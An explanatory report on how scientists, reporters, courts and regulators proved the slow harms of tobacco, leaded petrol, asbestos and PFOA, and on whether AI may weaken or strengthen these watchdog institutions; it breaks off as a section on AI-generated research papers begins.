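# Independent science, journalism and courts as checks on slow harms when information passes through AI

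## What are the watchdogs that correct slow harms, and why might AI affect them?

A slow harm is damage that builds up over years, so no single event reveals it. Smoking, leaded petrol and several industrial chemicals caused such harm in the twentieth century. Societies brought them under control late and only in part, after independent scientists measured the damage, reporters exposed it, courts forced companies to hand over their records and regulators acted. Much research, journalism and legal work now passes through artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly programs that read and write text. This may weaken the institutions that find and prove slow harms or increase their capacity, and the effect may differ between institutions.

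### Why someone has to look

Unlike an explosion, a slow harm usually has to be discovered. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) describes a wider category of "creeping crises", which are threats to shared values or life-sustaining systems that develop over time, produce warning incidents, get uneven attention and meet an insufficient response. One example is antibiotic resistance. Doctors overprescribe for many years, some bacteria adapt, and the consequences appear as scattered infections in hospitals. Officials who deal well with one such symptom can make matters worse, because attention then fades while the cause keeps growing. The paper defines a crisis partly by the attention it gets, which makes "crisis" a looser notion than "harm", since lead damages a child's brain whether or not anyone is worried about it.

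Most slow harms are also diffuse, meaning that they are spread thinly across many people, so each case looks like chance or has other possible causes. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) imagine a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, where 30 per cent develop cancer but only 10 per cent know that they are ill. A researcher would struggle to find the rest, because asking people about their symptoms changes what they notice. Even a patient with a diagnosis cannot tell from the tumour alone whether the test site caused it.

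A harm that nobody can see in one patient may show up in a large group. Epidemiology, the study of how disease and its causes vary across populations, works mainly by comparing people exposed to a suspected cause with people who were not. The two standard designs are the case-control study, which compares the histories of sick and healthy people, and the cohort study, which follows exposed and unexposed people through time. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) points out that if everyone has the same exposure, both designs miss its effect and show only who was more susceptible. In a country where every adult smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. They could not calculate relative risk, the usual measure of a cause's strength, because it divides the rate of illness among the exposed by the rate among the unexposed,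 and nobody would be unexposed.

### Six steps from damage to remedy

Independent scientists, investigative reporters, courts and regulators do most of the work of finding and proving harms, and in that role they are watchdog institutions. In *Knowledge Institutions and Resisting ‘Truth Decay’* (2025), the constitutional scholar Vicki Jackson describes a related category, "knowledge institutions". These are lasting bodies with a central purpose of producing, preserving or spreading knowledge, and they include universities, the truth-seeking press, courts and the government offices that collect reliable data. Jackson values them partly because they do not coerce anyone in their knowledge work. Regulators belong among the watchdogs because correcting a harm requires coercion at some point.

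The work divides into six steps. In practice they overlap, and people often have to go back to an earlier one.

| Step | What it takes | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Suspecting that scattered cases belong together | Patients, workers, doctors, scientists, regulators' monitoring staff |
| Measuring | Counting the damage and how it varies with exposure | Scientists, regulators |
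| Attributing | Ruling out other causes | Scientists, and later courts |
| Obtaining internal records | Learning what a company knew, and when | Courts and regulators by legal order, reporters through leaks |
| Making it public | Turning the finding into something people hear about and understand | Reporters |
| Compelling change | Bans, limits, warnings, damages | Regulators, courts, legislatures |

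People have to notice a harm before they can seek a remedy for it, a step Felstiner and colleagues call "naming". Their example is asbestosis, a lung disease that was acknowledged and became a ground for compensation only when shipyard workers stopped taking it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. A worker who then holds the employer or the manufacturer responsible is "blaming", and one who asks for a remedy is "claiming". Only a small fraction of injuries get that far, and most drop out early, before any lawyer or official has heard of them. Felstiner and colleagues concluded that reforms that make courts easier to use may mostly help people who had already got through the earlier stages. The same objection applies to a tool that only makes it cheaper to file a claim.

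Scientists do most of the work of measuring slow harms and identifying their causes, but they study some substances far more than others. Philippe Grandjean, an environmental health researcher, counted which substances 78 environmental and toxicological journals covered between 2000 and 2009, and reported the result in the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance*. Twenty chemicals out of many thousands accounted for 12 per cent of all the links between articles and substances. The ten most studied were all metals, if arsenic counts as one, and researchers had already studied them heavily in the previous century. In the 1980s, a US National Research Council study found that 78 per cent of the most commonly produced industrial chemicals lacked even minimal toxicity data, and later follow-up found little improvement. Grandjean also writes that when a study finds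 no statistically significant effect, people often take it as evidence that a substance is safe, although the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect the damage.

Outside research cannot substitute for internal records, such as a memo showing that a company already knew of a harm. The main legal route to these records is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents. The legal scholar Wagner (2006) argues in *When All Else Fails* that regulators do not always protect the public better than private lawsuits do, contrary to the common view. When manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge a product's safety, she argues, suing them is sometimes the only way to make the product safer. *The Omniscient Agency Myth*, a post by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, gives an example in which litigation over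 the Dalkon Shield, a faulty contraceptive device, led the US Congress to legislate.

Slow harms are hard to publicise because news favours events. Rob Nixon, the literary scholar who coined the term "slow violence", writes in *Slow Violence, Gender, and the Environmentalism of the Poor* that people think of violence as newsworthy when it is sudden, bounded in time and aimed at particular bodies, so delayed damage needs stories and images good enough to make up for its lack of drama. Sometimes a chance event draws attention to a slow harm. American politicians avoided the subject of AIDS for years, and according to Boin and colleagues, it took the death of the film star Rock Hudson in 1985 for the Reagan administration to begin treating the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis.

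Even a well-proven and well-publicised harm can go uncorrected. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes nine histories of health hazards, among them lead in petrol and second-hand tobacco smoke, in which there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier. In its first report on the subject, in 2001, the agency wrote that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. Most of the cases in both reports involve warnings that nobody acted on, so the reports are better evidence of how delay happens than of how common it is. Still, the 2001 judgement is a reason to doubt that better information alone would shorten the delay.

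### What keeps the watchdogs independent

A company has obvious reasons to prefer that nobody completes the six steps. A set of separations, none of them perfect, stops it from steering the people who do the work.

Independence depends most plainly on who pays for the work. When Grandjean wrote, industry funded more than half of research and development in the European Union, and public sources funded slightly more than a third. A scientist with public money is in a different position from one whose laboratory depends on the maker of the product. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Journalism and Academia*, Jackson compares how universities and newsrooms protect their independence. A professor with tenure cannot easily be fired over an unwelcome result. Few reporters have similar protection, and they rely more on editors, a professional culture that prizes accuracy, and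 rules that keep the newsroom apart from the business side. Jackson acknowledges that universities hand more and more teaching to staff without tenure, that news organisations are short of money, and that disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it.

The watchdogs also draw on separate evidence. An epidemiologist has health records, a reporter has sources inside the company, a plaintiff's lawyer has documents from discovery, and a regulator may have inspection reports. Unlike scientists and reporters, courts and regulators can legally enforce their requests for evidence. There is also rivalry within each profession. Reporters compete for scoops, reviewers look for flaws in each other's studies, and lawyers in court face opponents paid to challenge their evidence. The professions also work at different speeds. A daily reporter has hours, an investigative reporter has months, and an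 academic often has years, so one profession may still be working on a question after another has dropped it.

Agreement between watchdogs is useful evidence only if they could have disagreed. A newspaper adds evidence when it confirms a scientist's finding from its own documents, but it adds almost none if it relied on the same faulty database as the scientist.

### Where AI comes in

A language model is an AI system that can produce and analyse text after being trained on a very large amount of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, typically many billions of them, until it predicts the next piece of text well. Further training makes it follow instructions and answer questions. Developers now commonly connect it to tools so that it can search the web, run code or work through a long task on its own.

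The basic procedure does not guarantee that the text is true. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls false content that a model generates with confidence "confabulation". One example is a fabricated citation, in which the model cites a source that does not exist or does not contain what the model attributes to it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) observes that such errors do not affect everyone equally. A specialist can compare the sources and catch the mistake, while a lay person using the same program may be unable to notice it.

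Watchdogs can use AI as a tool, as when an epidemiologist uses it to read thousands of papers, a reporter to sort leaked files or a lawyer to draft a brief. AI may also come to act more like a colleague. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) considers systems that pursue questions without sustained human input and add to shared knowledge themselves, which would make them participants in the inquiry.

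AI is also a channel for information when someone learns about a chemical from a chatbot or an automatic summary and never opens the study or the newspaper. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) examines an advanced form of this, the AI-generated encyclopedia Grokipedia. Its system both writes the claims and picks the sources that support them, without a person directly involved, and it is unclear who is responsible for an error.

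Finally, like any product, AI may itself do slow harm, for instance by letting people's skills decay. If nearly everyone uses it, researchers will have trouble finding a comparison group, which is Rose's problem again. One company can also occupy all three places at once. A reporter might investigate what a company's chatbot does to teenagers, sort the documents with that company's model, and reach readers through its summaries.

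### Two expectations

On one view, AI will overload the watchdogs, cut their income or mislead them. It makes plausible papers, complaints and legal filings quick to produce, while checking them still takes skilled people's time. It answers readers' questions with material from news sites, which then lose readers and income. It also introduces errors into work that people no longer check line by line. The legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, take the most sweeping position, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. They name three mechanisms. People hand over skilled tasks and lose expertise; automated decisions remove the moments at which someone would have stopped to think or object; and people deal less with each other, so institutions lose the solidarity and honest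 argument by which they adapt. They argue that these harms arise even when people use the systems as designed, so on their account good intentions offer no protection. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a narrower worry, that a single AI interface could displace peer review, second opinions and adversarial scrutiny, all of which depend on having more than one source of judgement.

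AI could instead strengthen these watchdogs, because much evidence has gone unexamined for lack of labour. Thousands of chemicals have little safety data. Companies in litigation can hand over more documents than any team of lawyers can read, and nobody has had time to compare the hospital notes, court files and local inspection reports that sit in archives. If reading, searching and measuring come to take much less labour, a small university group or a local newspaper could attempt work that once needed a large staff, and find harms that earlier watchdogs missed. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes a version of this case for research. It favours developing AI systems that do science, provided that scientific institutions reform to deal with them, and lists among the dangers that people may lose the incentive to become experts.

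Much of the disagreement is about what AI makes easier. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) distinguishes judgement from text that looks like competent judgement. A model that drafts a peer review is predicting what a competent reviewer would conclude, and the prediction may be right without anyone having reviewed the paper. Scientific institutions produce judgement, so easily produced imitations threaten them in a way that cheap steam power never threatened factories, but only if audiences accept the imitations as real judgement. The six steps also differ in what has slowed them. AI's ability to read large amounts of text quickly could help a great deal with noticing and measuring, but it does not give anyone the right to see a company's files or make a government willing to act.

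Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this path with an abrupt takeover. The loss would be slow and diffuse, and it could affect the watchdogs themselves, since AI might also replace scientists, reporters, judges and regulators.

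## How were tobacco, leaded petrol and industrial chemicals proved harmful?

Unusually full records show how people proved four slow harms of the twentieth century: those of cigarettes, leaded petrol, asbestos and PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. In each case, people eventually completed every step from noticing the damage to compelling change, but it took decades, and the speed sometimes depended on luck.

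### Tobacco

In England and Wales, doctors certified 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Nobody could tell the cause from the rise alone, and better diagnosis might have explained part of it. Richard Doll, who began studying the question with the statistician Austin Bradford Hill in the late 1940s, at first suspected the tar on the new roads. Smoking was hard to single out as the cause because nearly every man smoked cigarettes. Franz Müller, a doctor in Cologne, had reported in 1939 that lung cancer patients smoked far more heavily than healthy men, but his paper got little attention abroad.

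Two large case-control studies came out in 1950. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that 96.5 per cent of their male lung cancer patients had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, against 73.7 per cent of men in hospital without cancer. In London, Doll and Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the cancer patients and 27 of the others were non-smokers, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the cancer patients (647/2 divided by 622/27). That ratio depends on just 29 non-smokers. Nearly all the men smoked, which brought the study close to Rose's problem of a universal exposure. The amount smoked was firmer evidence, as 26 per cent of the cancer patients smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of the others.

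Sick people may remember their habits differently from healthy ones, so Doll and Hill followed up with a cohort study. In October 1951 they wrote to the roughly 60,000 doctors on the British medical register, asked how much they smoked, and tracked deaths among the 40,000 or so who replied. By 1954, 36 men in the analysis had died of lung cancer. All had smoked, and the death rate from lung cancer rose with the amount smoked. After fifty years of follow-up, Doll and his colleagues reported that lifelong smokers had died about ten years younger on average than men who never smoked.

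The statistician Ronald Fisher, who also advised the tobacco industry, objected that an inherited trait might cause both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated how common such a trait would have to be. If smokers got lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers, and the trait explained the whole difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody knew of such a trait, and it would also have to fade when people gave up cigarettes, because former smokers had a lower risk than those who carried on.

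Governments reacted slowly. The US Surgeon General declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in men in 1964, American packets carried a mild warning from 1966, and cigarette advertisements left American radio and television in 1971. Smokers who sued collected no damages for four decades, because the companies argued that the science was unsettled and that smokers had chosen the risk.

Those defences became much harder to sustain once outsiders could read the companies' own papers. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages. In May 1994, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of about 4,000 pages sent under the name "Mr. Butts". In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had written that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business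 of selling it. A month before the box arrived, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Brown & Williamson sued to get the papers back and lost, and the university put them online in 1995.

Minnesota and a health insurer sued the industry in 1994, with the state seeking to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers. The companies usually argued that smokers had chosen to smoke, but this defence worked less well against a state. Minnesota obtained some 35 million pages of documents through discovery. The trial opened in January 1998, and in May, before the jury began deliberating, the companies settled for more than $6 billion and agreed to keep the documents open to the public. That November, the four largest cigarette makers settled with 46 other states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop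 using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and close the research council through which they had contested the science.

The documents mattered most for proving what the companies knew. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to 24 per cent in 1998, and most of that fall came before the settlement and before Williams's papers were public.

### Leaded petrol

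Cigarette makers had to dispute evidence that independent scientists had gathered. Makers of leaded petrol had an easier time because there was hardly any independent evidence about its harms for about forty years.

In the early 1920s General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and in 1924 it set up the Ethyl Corporation with DuPont and Standard Oil to produce it. The US Surgeon General had already asked the companies whether they had considered public health, since lead builds up in the body from small daily doses. Thomas Midgley, General Motors' chief chemist, replied that they had no experimental data but expected the average street to be practically free of lead. Then workers who made the additive began to hallucinate and die. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, put the dead at a dozen or so. *New York Times* reporters got little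 help from the companies and hospitals but found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at a single plant. Needleman later became a central figure in the dispute, so their chapter is partly a participant's account.

The poisoned workers made headlines, but the exhaust would slowly harm everyone who breathed it. At a hearing in Washington in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly all petrol would contain lead before the public or the government noticed. The president of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God". A committee of scientists then had seven months to study the additive, and examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer and wider exposure might prove harmful and urged the government to keep investigating.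 The Public Health Service never did, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive.

Most of the research on leaded petrol came from a Cincinnati laboratory run by the toxicologist Robert Kehoe. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes him as the lead industry's designated spokesman. Kehoe compared workers who handled the lead additive with men who had other jobs in the same plant. He found lead in the excreta of both groups and concluded that it occurred naturally in the body and could not be very harmful. Critics had already pointed out that everyone in the plant might be breathing the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for a better comparison group in a remote farming village outside Mexico City. The villagers also had lead in their bodies, which he took as confirmation of his conclusion.

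Clair Patterson, a geochemist, used the pre-industrial past as his comparison group. He had worked out the age of the Earth by measuring isotopes, and the difficulty of keeping stray lead out of his samples showed him how much of it there was. He later measured lead in dated layers of Greenland ice and in ancient mummies. He and his colleagues concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. In a 1965 paper, he argued that a level of lead could be typical without being natural or safe. The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper, and Kehoe recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it.

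Patterson had shown that the exposure was unnatural, but not that it hurt anyone. Proving harm took public money, which the US government began to provide in 1970. Needleman collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, because teeth store lead for years, whereas blood mainly reflects recent exposure. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported on 58 children with a lot of lead in their teeth and 100 with little. After they adjusted for differences such as the parents' education, the high-lead children scored between four and five points lower on IQ tests. The industry called this difference small, and for one child it may be. But if IQ follows a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a five-point fall in the average raises the share of children below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent.

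The phase-out had already begun by 1979, partly because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. General Motors had decided to fit these to its cars to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that engineers might find a substitute for platinum and that lead would then return, so in 1973 it ordered a gradual reduction on health grounds as well. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, but in 1976 an appeal court reversed the decision and held that, under the Clean Air Act, regulation should come before the harm. The United States finished removing lead from petrol in 1995.

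The phase-out of leaded petrol provided some of the best evidence. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Children's average fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans and house paint in those years, so petrol does not account for the whole fall.

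### PFOA

Most of the epidemiology on PFOA followed from a lawsuit. Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, sued DuPont in 1999 on behalf of a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying next to a company landfill. In discovery DuPont had to hand over about 110,000 pages, which repeatedly mentioned PFOA, a chemical no regulator controlled at the time. DuPont had detected it in local drinking water in 1984 but had not told the residents. *Emerging toxicological awareness of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* reports that researchers had published little on the toxicity of such chemicals before 2000, although company files recorded ill effects in mice, rats, rabbits and monkeys. In 2001 Bilott sent his evidence to the EPA and brought a class action for people who had drunk the water.

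In an unusual settlement, DuPont and the residents jointly chose three epidemiologists to determine whether PFOA causes disease, rather than arguing the question before a jury. The group was called the C8 Science Panel, after the eight carbon atoms in the PFOA molecule. DuPont agreed in advance that if the panel linked a disease to PFOA, it would not dispute in the residents' claims that PFOA could cause that disease. DuPont also paid for a survey that took blood and medical histories from 69,030 people in 2005 and 2006, at $400 each.

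*Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health* (Steenland, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes how the panel estimated the amount of PFOA in each resident's blood in past years, using the factory's emissions, a model of how the chemical moved through air and water, and the places where the person had lived. The estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with the levels measured in the blood samples, so they captured about half the variation between people. The panel ran 11 studies and in 2012 reported a "probable link" with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no such link for many others, including coronary artery disease.

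The panel studied PFOA's effects by comparing heavily exposed people in the valley with lightly exposed ones. *PFOA and Cancer in a Highly Exposed Community* (Nicole, 2013) gives an estimate that 98 per cent of Americans have PFOA in their blood, so an unexposed comparison group hardly exists. Residents near the plant averaged about 80 nanograms per millilitre, against less than 5 in ordinary populations, and their levels varied widely enough to make the comparison possible.

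"Probable link" meant more likely than not, the standard of proof in a civil court, and scientists have kept reassessing the evidence since. Steenland and Fletcher, both former members of the panel, and their co-authors judged in 2020 that the cancer evidence was supportive but not definitive, and that the case on thyroid disease had weakened. Boston, Keck and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm Roux, go further in *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology* (2025) and reject a causal link with kidney cancer or thyroid disease. They cite a 2023 study of a mixed American population in which people with more PFOA in their blood had no more kidney cancer, which counts against the panel's conclusion. They are less convincing where they rely on results that are not statistically significant, such as a pooled estimate of 23 per cent extra cancer risk, with a range from 1 per cent less to 51 per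 cent more. Such an estimate is weak evidence of harm and even weaker evidence of safety. In IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid (PFOS)* (2025), a working group of the World Health Organization's cancer agency called the human evidence limited, while noting associations with kidney and testicular cancer. It still classed PFOA as carcinogenic because it also gave weight to animal and laboratory evidence.

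In 2017, before there was agreement on PFOA's harms, DuPont and its spin-off Chemours settled about 3,500 claims for $671 million. The main American manufacturers had by then joined a programme to stop making and using PFOA by 2015. In April 2024 the EPA limited it in drinking water to 4 parts per trillion, but the limit is not yet binding. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, the agency proposed in May 2026 to give water suppliers two more years to comply, until 2031. Jones (2026) reported in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* that the proposal was still not final on 21 November.

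### Asbestos and the length of the delay

The longest of the four delays involved asbestos, a mineral fibre that resists fire. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, described the jagged particles in asbestos dust and the damage they did to workers' lungs. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that nobody refuted such reports and that officials ignored them. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said the other nine people in his workroom had all died at about thirty, but the inquiry did not check this. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers because of the danger to their health.

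In 1930, two British inspectors examined 363 asbestos workers and found the scarring disease asbestosis in a quarter of them, and in 66 per cent of those with twenty years or more in the job. The government introduced dust regulations the next year but prosecuted only two firms under them before 1969. Doll showed in 1955 that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960, doctors in South Africa traced 45 of 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, to asbestos exposure. For some of those patients, the only exposure was playing on the waste dumps as children. Britain banned all asbestos in 1998–99, and the European Union adopted a ban that member states had to apply by 2005.

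| Harm | First credible warning | Decisive proof | Effective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1939, Müller's study in Cologne | 1950–54, case-control studies and the first results on British doctors | Gradual from 1964; US settlement in 1998 |
| Leaded petrol | 1922–25, letters and the Washington hearing | 1965 for the scale of exposure, 1979 for harm to children | US phase-out, 1973–95 |
| Asbestos | 1898, Deane's report | 1930 for asbestosis, 1955 for lung cancer, 1960–64 for mesothelioma | UK and EU bans, 1998–2005 |
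| PFOA | 1961, animal tests inside DuPont; 2001 for outsiders | 2012, C8 Science Panel, still disputed for some diseases | Manufacturers' phase-out by 2015; US water limit set in 2024, not yet binding |

These dates are partly a matter of judgement. In *Too little, too late*, an article on the 1931 regulations, Bartrip describes the references to asbestos from the late 1890s as isolated and notes that the conventional view put recognition of the danger in the mid to late 1920s. If we count from then, banning asbestos took about seventy years instead of a hundred. The table also shows that action sometimes came before proof and sometimes long after it. The EPA ordered cuts in petrol lead six years before Needleman published his study of teeth, while the European asbestos bans came more than thirty years after the mesothelioma studies.

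Part of the delay over asbestos came from how slowly its diseases develop. Lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after first exposure and mesothelioma after about 40. By the time researchers prove that a certain amount of dust kills, factories have usually become cleaner, and the owners can say that the deaths reflect old conditions. Nobody can test that claim for another few decades, by which time conditions have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". They also describe a "pensioners' party fallacy", in which managers and workers pointed to the healthy old men at the company's annual pensioners' party as evidence that the work was safe, overlooking those who had died.

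### How companies slowed the proof

A company that wants delay only has to keep the question of its product's safety open, without showing that the product is safe. Brown & Williamson described this strategy in an internal memo of 1969, which included the line "Doubt is our product". Much of the material for such doubt comes from scientists, who are trained to state their uncertainties.

In January 1954 the tobacco companies published a joint advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers, promising to pay for research into smoking and health. Over the following decades their research council gave out roughly $300 million. Many recipients were respectable scientists, and much of their work was useful research on how cancer arises in general, but it was unlikely to settle whether cigarettes cause it. As long as the research went on, the companies could say that the question was still under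 study.

The lead industry's approach was simpler and arguably more effective. It controlled the research on its own product. Before the 1925 hearing, General Motors had paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals, on terms that let the Ethyl Corporation comment on drafts and approve them before publication. The bureau replaced the word "lead" with "ethyl" in its internal letters, and it published a reassuring report the day after the fifth worker from one plant died. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, then vouched for the product's complete safety in an unsigned editorial in a public health journal. In private, he agreed with a colleague who thought that lead did not belong in the human body. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission forbade competitors to criticise leaded petrol, on the ground that it was entirely safe.

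Scientists who persisted risked their careers. Patterson said that men from Ethyl offered him research money for results that would suit them. After he refused, the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing contract with him, the American Petroleum Institute ended another, and trustees of his university asked his department's chairman to fire him. In the 1990s, two psychologists hired by the defence in a lead pollution case accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. A university hearing board cleared him.

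Asbestos companies relied more on suppressing evidence. Directors of Turner Brothers, the British firm that had invited Doll to study its workers, tried to stop him from publishing. The American company Johns-Manville hid workers' health records from them, according to the magazine Prospect.

These tactics would have worked less well if manufacturers had had to prove their products safe. Several doctors at the 1925 hearing wanted leaded petrol off the market until somebody had shown it to be safe. The industry replied that the benefits were certain and the harm to the public was speculative. This was true in 1925, largely because nobody had looked for the harm. Governments could also demand proof of harm. In the 1980s British ministers asked an expert panel whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children "obvious harm", a standard that a loss of a few IQ points could not meet.

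### What each institution added

Only scientists could make the comparison needed to measure the risk behind scattered deaths. Reporters and lawyers had victims and documents, but they could not have learned from a memo that smokers lose ten years of life. Even scientists depended on whoever controlled the data. Irving Selikoff, who studied asbestos disease in the United States, asked a manufacturer for its personnel records. It refused, so he used a trade union's membership lists. He found asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years of exposure.

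Reporters were most effective at getting politicians to act faster. A British government inquiry recommended tighter asbestos rules in 1979, but little happened until 1982. That year, Yorkshire Television broadcast a two-hour documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman who was dying of mesothelioma after working at an asbestos plant for a few months. Doll criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional, but the government adopted the recommendations. Work like this needs newsrooms with time and money, and many local newspapers have since closed. Reporters can also spread false reassurance as readily as warnings. In November 1924, a few days after the deaths at the Standard Oil plant, the *New York Times* reported in a headline that experiments with exhaust fumes had shown no danger to the public.

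Courts could force companies to open their files, and did so on a scale that nobody else in these histories matched. Plaintiffs used the same power in the social media trials of 2026. Researchers can also use the files after a case ends. Geoffrey Tweedale based *Magic Mineral to Killer Dust*, his history of Turner Brothers' parent group, Turner & Newall, on a vast company archive released through American litigation. Courts can also make a defendant pay for science. Without the West Virginia settlement, it is hard to see who would have tested the blood of 69,000 people. But a court has to wait for someone to sue, and it decides only the case between those parties. A regulator could remove lead from petrol across the whole country, including for people who had never heard of the dispute. It could also keep measuring air and blood afterwards, which is how Americans learned that the policy had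 worked.

Many of the earliest warnings came from people outside the four institutions or in their lower ranks, such as family doctors, union officials and Deane, whom the medical profession would not have considered an expert. Several of them noticed the harm decades before anyone with authority agreed to measure it.

### What the four histories leave out

All four cases are harms that somebody eventually proved. A chemical that slightly raises the rate of a common illness everywhere, without an unusually high dose in any factory town, may never be proved harmful. Nobody knows how many harms of this kind there are, so the four cases can't show how often science, journalism and courts eventually prove slow harms.

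The European Environment Agency's collections have a related problem. Its editors and advisers picked the topics, and according to the agency's *Introduction* (2013) to the second volume, the chapter authors were substantially involved in the subjects they describe. They therefore have knowledge that outsiders lack, but also loyalties. In most of the cases, the early warnings turned out to be right. Nobody collects false alarms as carefully, and a reader who saw only these cases would think that every warning deserves action.

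The European Environment Agency tried to correct for this. *In conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same volume, reports a review of 88 supposed false alarms, which found that only four were actually false alarms. One was the American overreaction to swine flu in the 1970s. The result is useful evidence against the claim that regulators constantly panic over nothing. It does not show what proportion of all early warnings are mistaken, because critics had already put forward the 88 cases as false alarms, and most weak warnings never lead to a regulation that anyone would complain about.

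Correction also came after much of the damage had been done. Asbestos imports into the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s, more than twenty years before the ban. Because the diseases take so long to develop, Gee and Greenberg expected between 250,000 and 400,000 further deaths there over the following decades. They cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands which estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, once experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims. Greenpeace was not neutral, and the figure assumes that a ban would have worked at once, but even half that number would be a heavy toll for a 28-year delay. The United States burned leaded petrol for seventy years, and much of the lead is still in the soil.

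Early proof also tends to understate a harm. Researchers linked asbestos to asbestosis before they linked it to cancer, and smoking to lung cancer before heart disease. In the 1960s, American health authorities regarded 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of a child's blood as the threshold for concern. They had lowered it to 10 by the early 1990s, and researchers have since found effects on IQ below that. A regulator who waits for firm evidence of the first known effect will usually still underestimate the harm when they act.

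Politics explains some of the timing of the move to unleaded petrol better than evidence does. In April 1983 a British royal commission recommended that new cars should run on unleaded petrol, and the government accepted within half an hour of publication. Ministers had rejected the same step two years earlier, but since then a campaign group backed by a millionaire had made lead a public issue, and a general election was close. Germany, alarmed about its dying forests, wanted cars to have catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants. Lead damages these converters, so Germany supported the British request for a change in European law. The law might have come later or not at all if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead.

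Substitutes also mattered, but having one was never enough. Midgley praised alcohol as an anti-knock fuel in 1921, before General Motors invested in lead and he began to deny that any alternative existed. Mineral wool, an alternative to asbestos, insulated many American oil refineries in the 1940s and 1950s, while cartels in the asbestos industry tried to hold such products back. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee telling him over wine that the company's economists expected sales of leaded petrol to level off, so it would not spend $100 million developing a safer additive. On that account, the argument about children's health had little influence on the decision. Substitutes can also bring new risks. DuPont replaced PFOA with a related compound it called GenX. The EPA limited GenX in drinking water in the same rule of April 2024, and in May 2026 it proposed to withdraw that limit.

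## Does AI make research on harms more or less reliable?

Scientists prove a slow harm by measuring it and then answering their critics, and AI now helps with both. So far it has done more to speed up the writing of papers than to make their findings reliable. Checking findings is harder to automate than writing them up, partly because a study with no visible mistake can still produce a false finding.

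### A flood of papers from one survey

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) aims to interview, examine and take samples from about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle. An earlier round measured the fall in Americans' blood lead as the country phased out leaded petrol. Anyone can download the data, which covered more than 700 variables in the latest cycle, and free software loads them directly into a statistics program.

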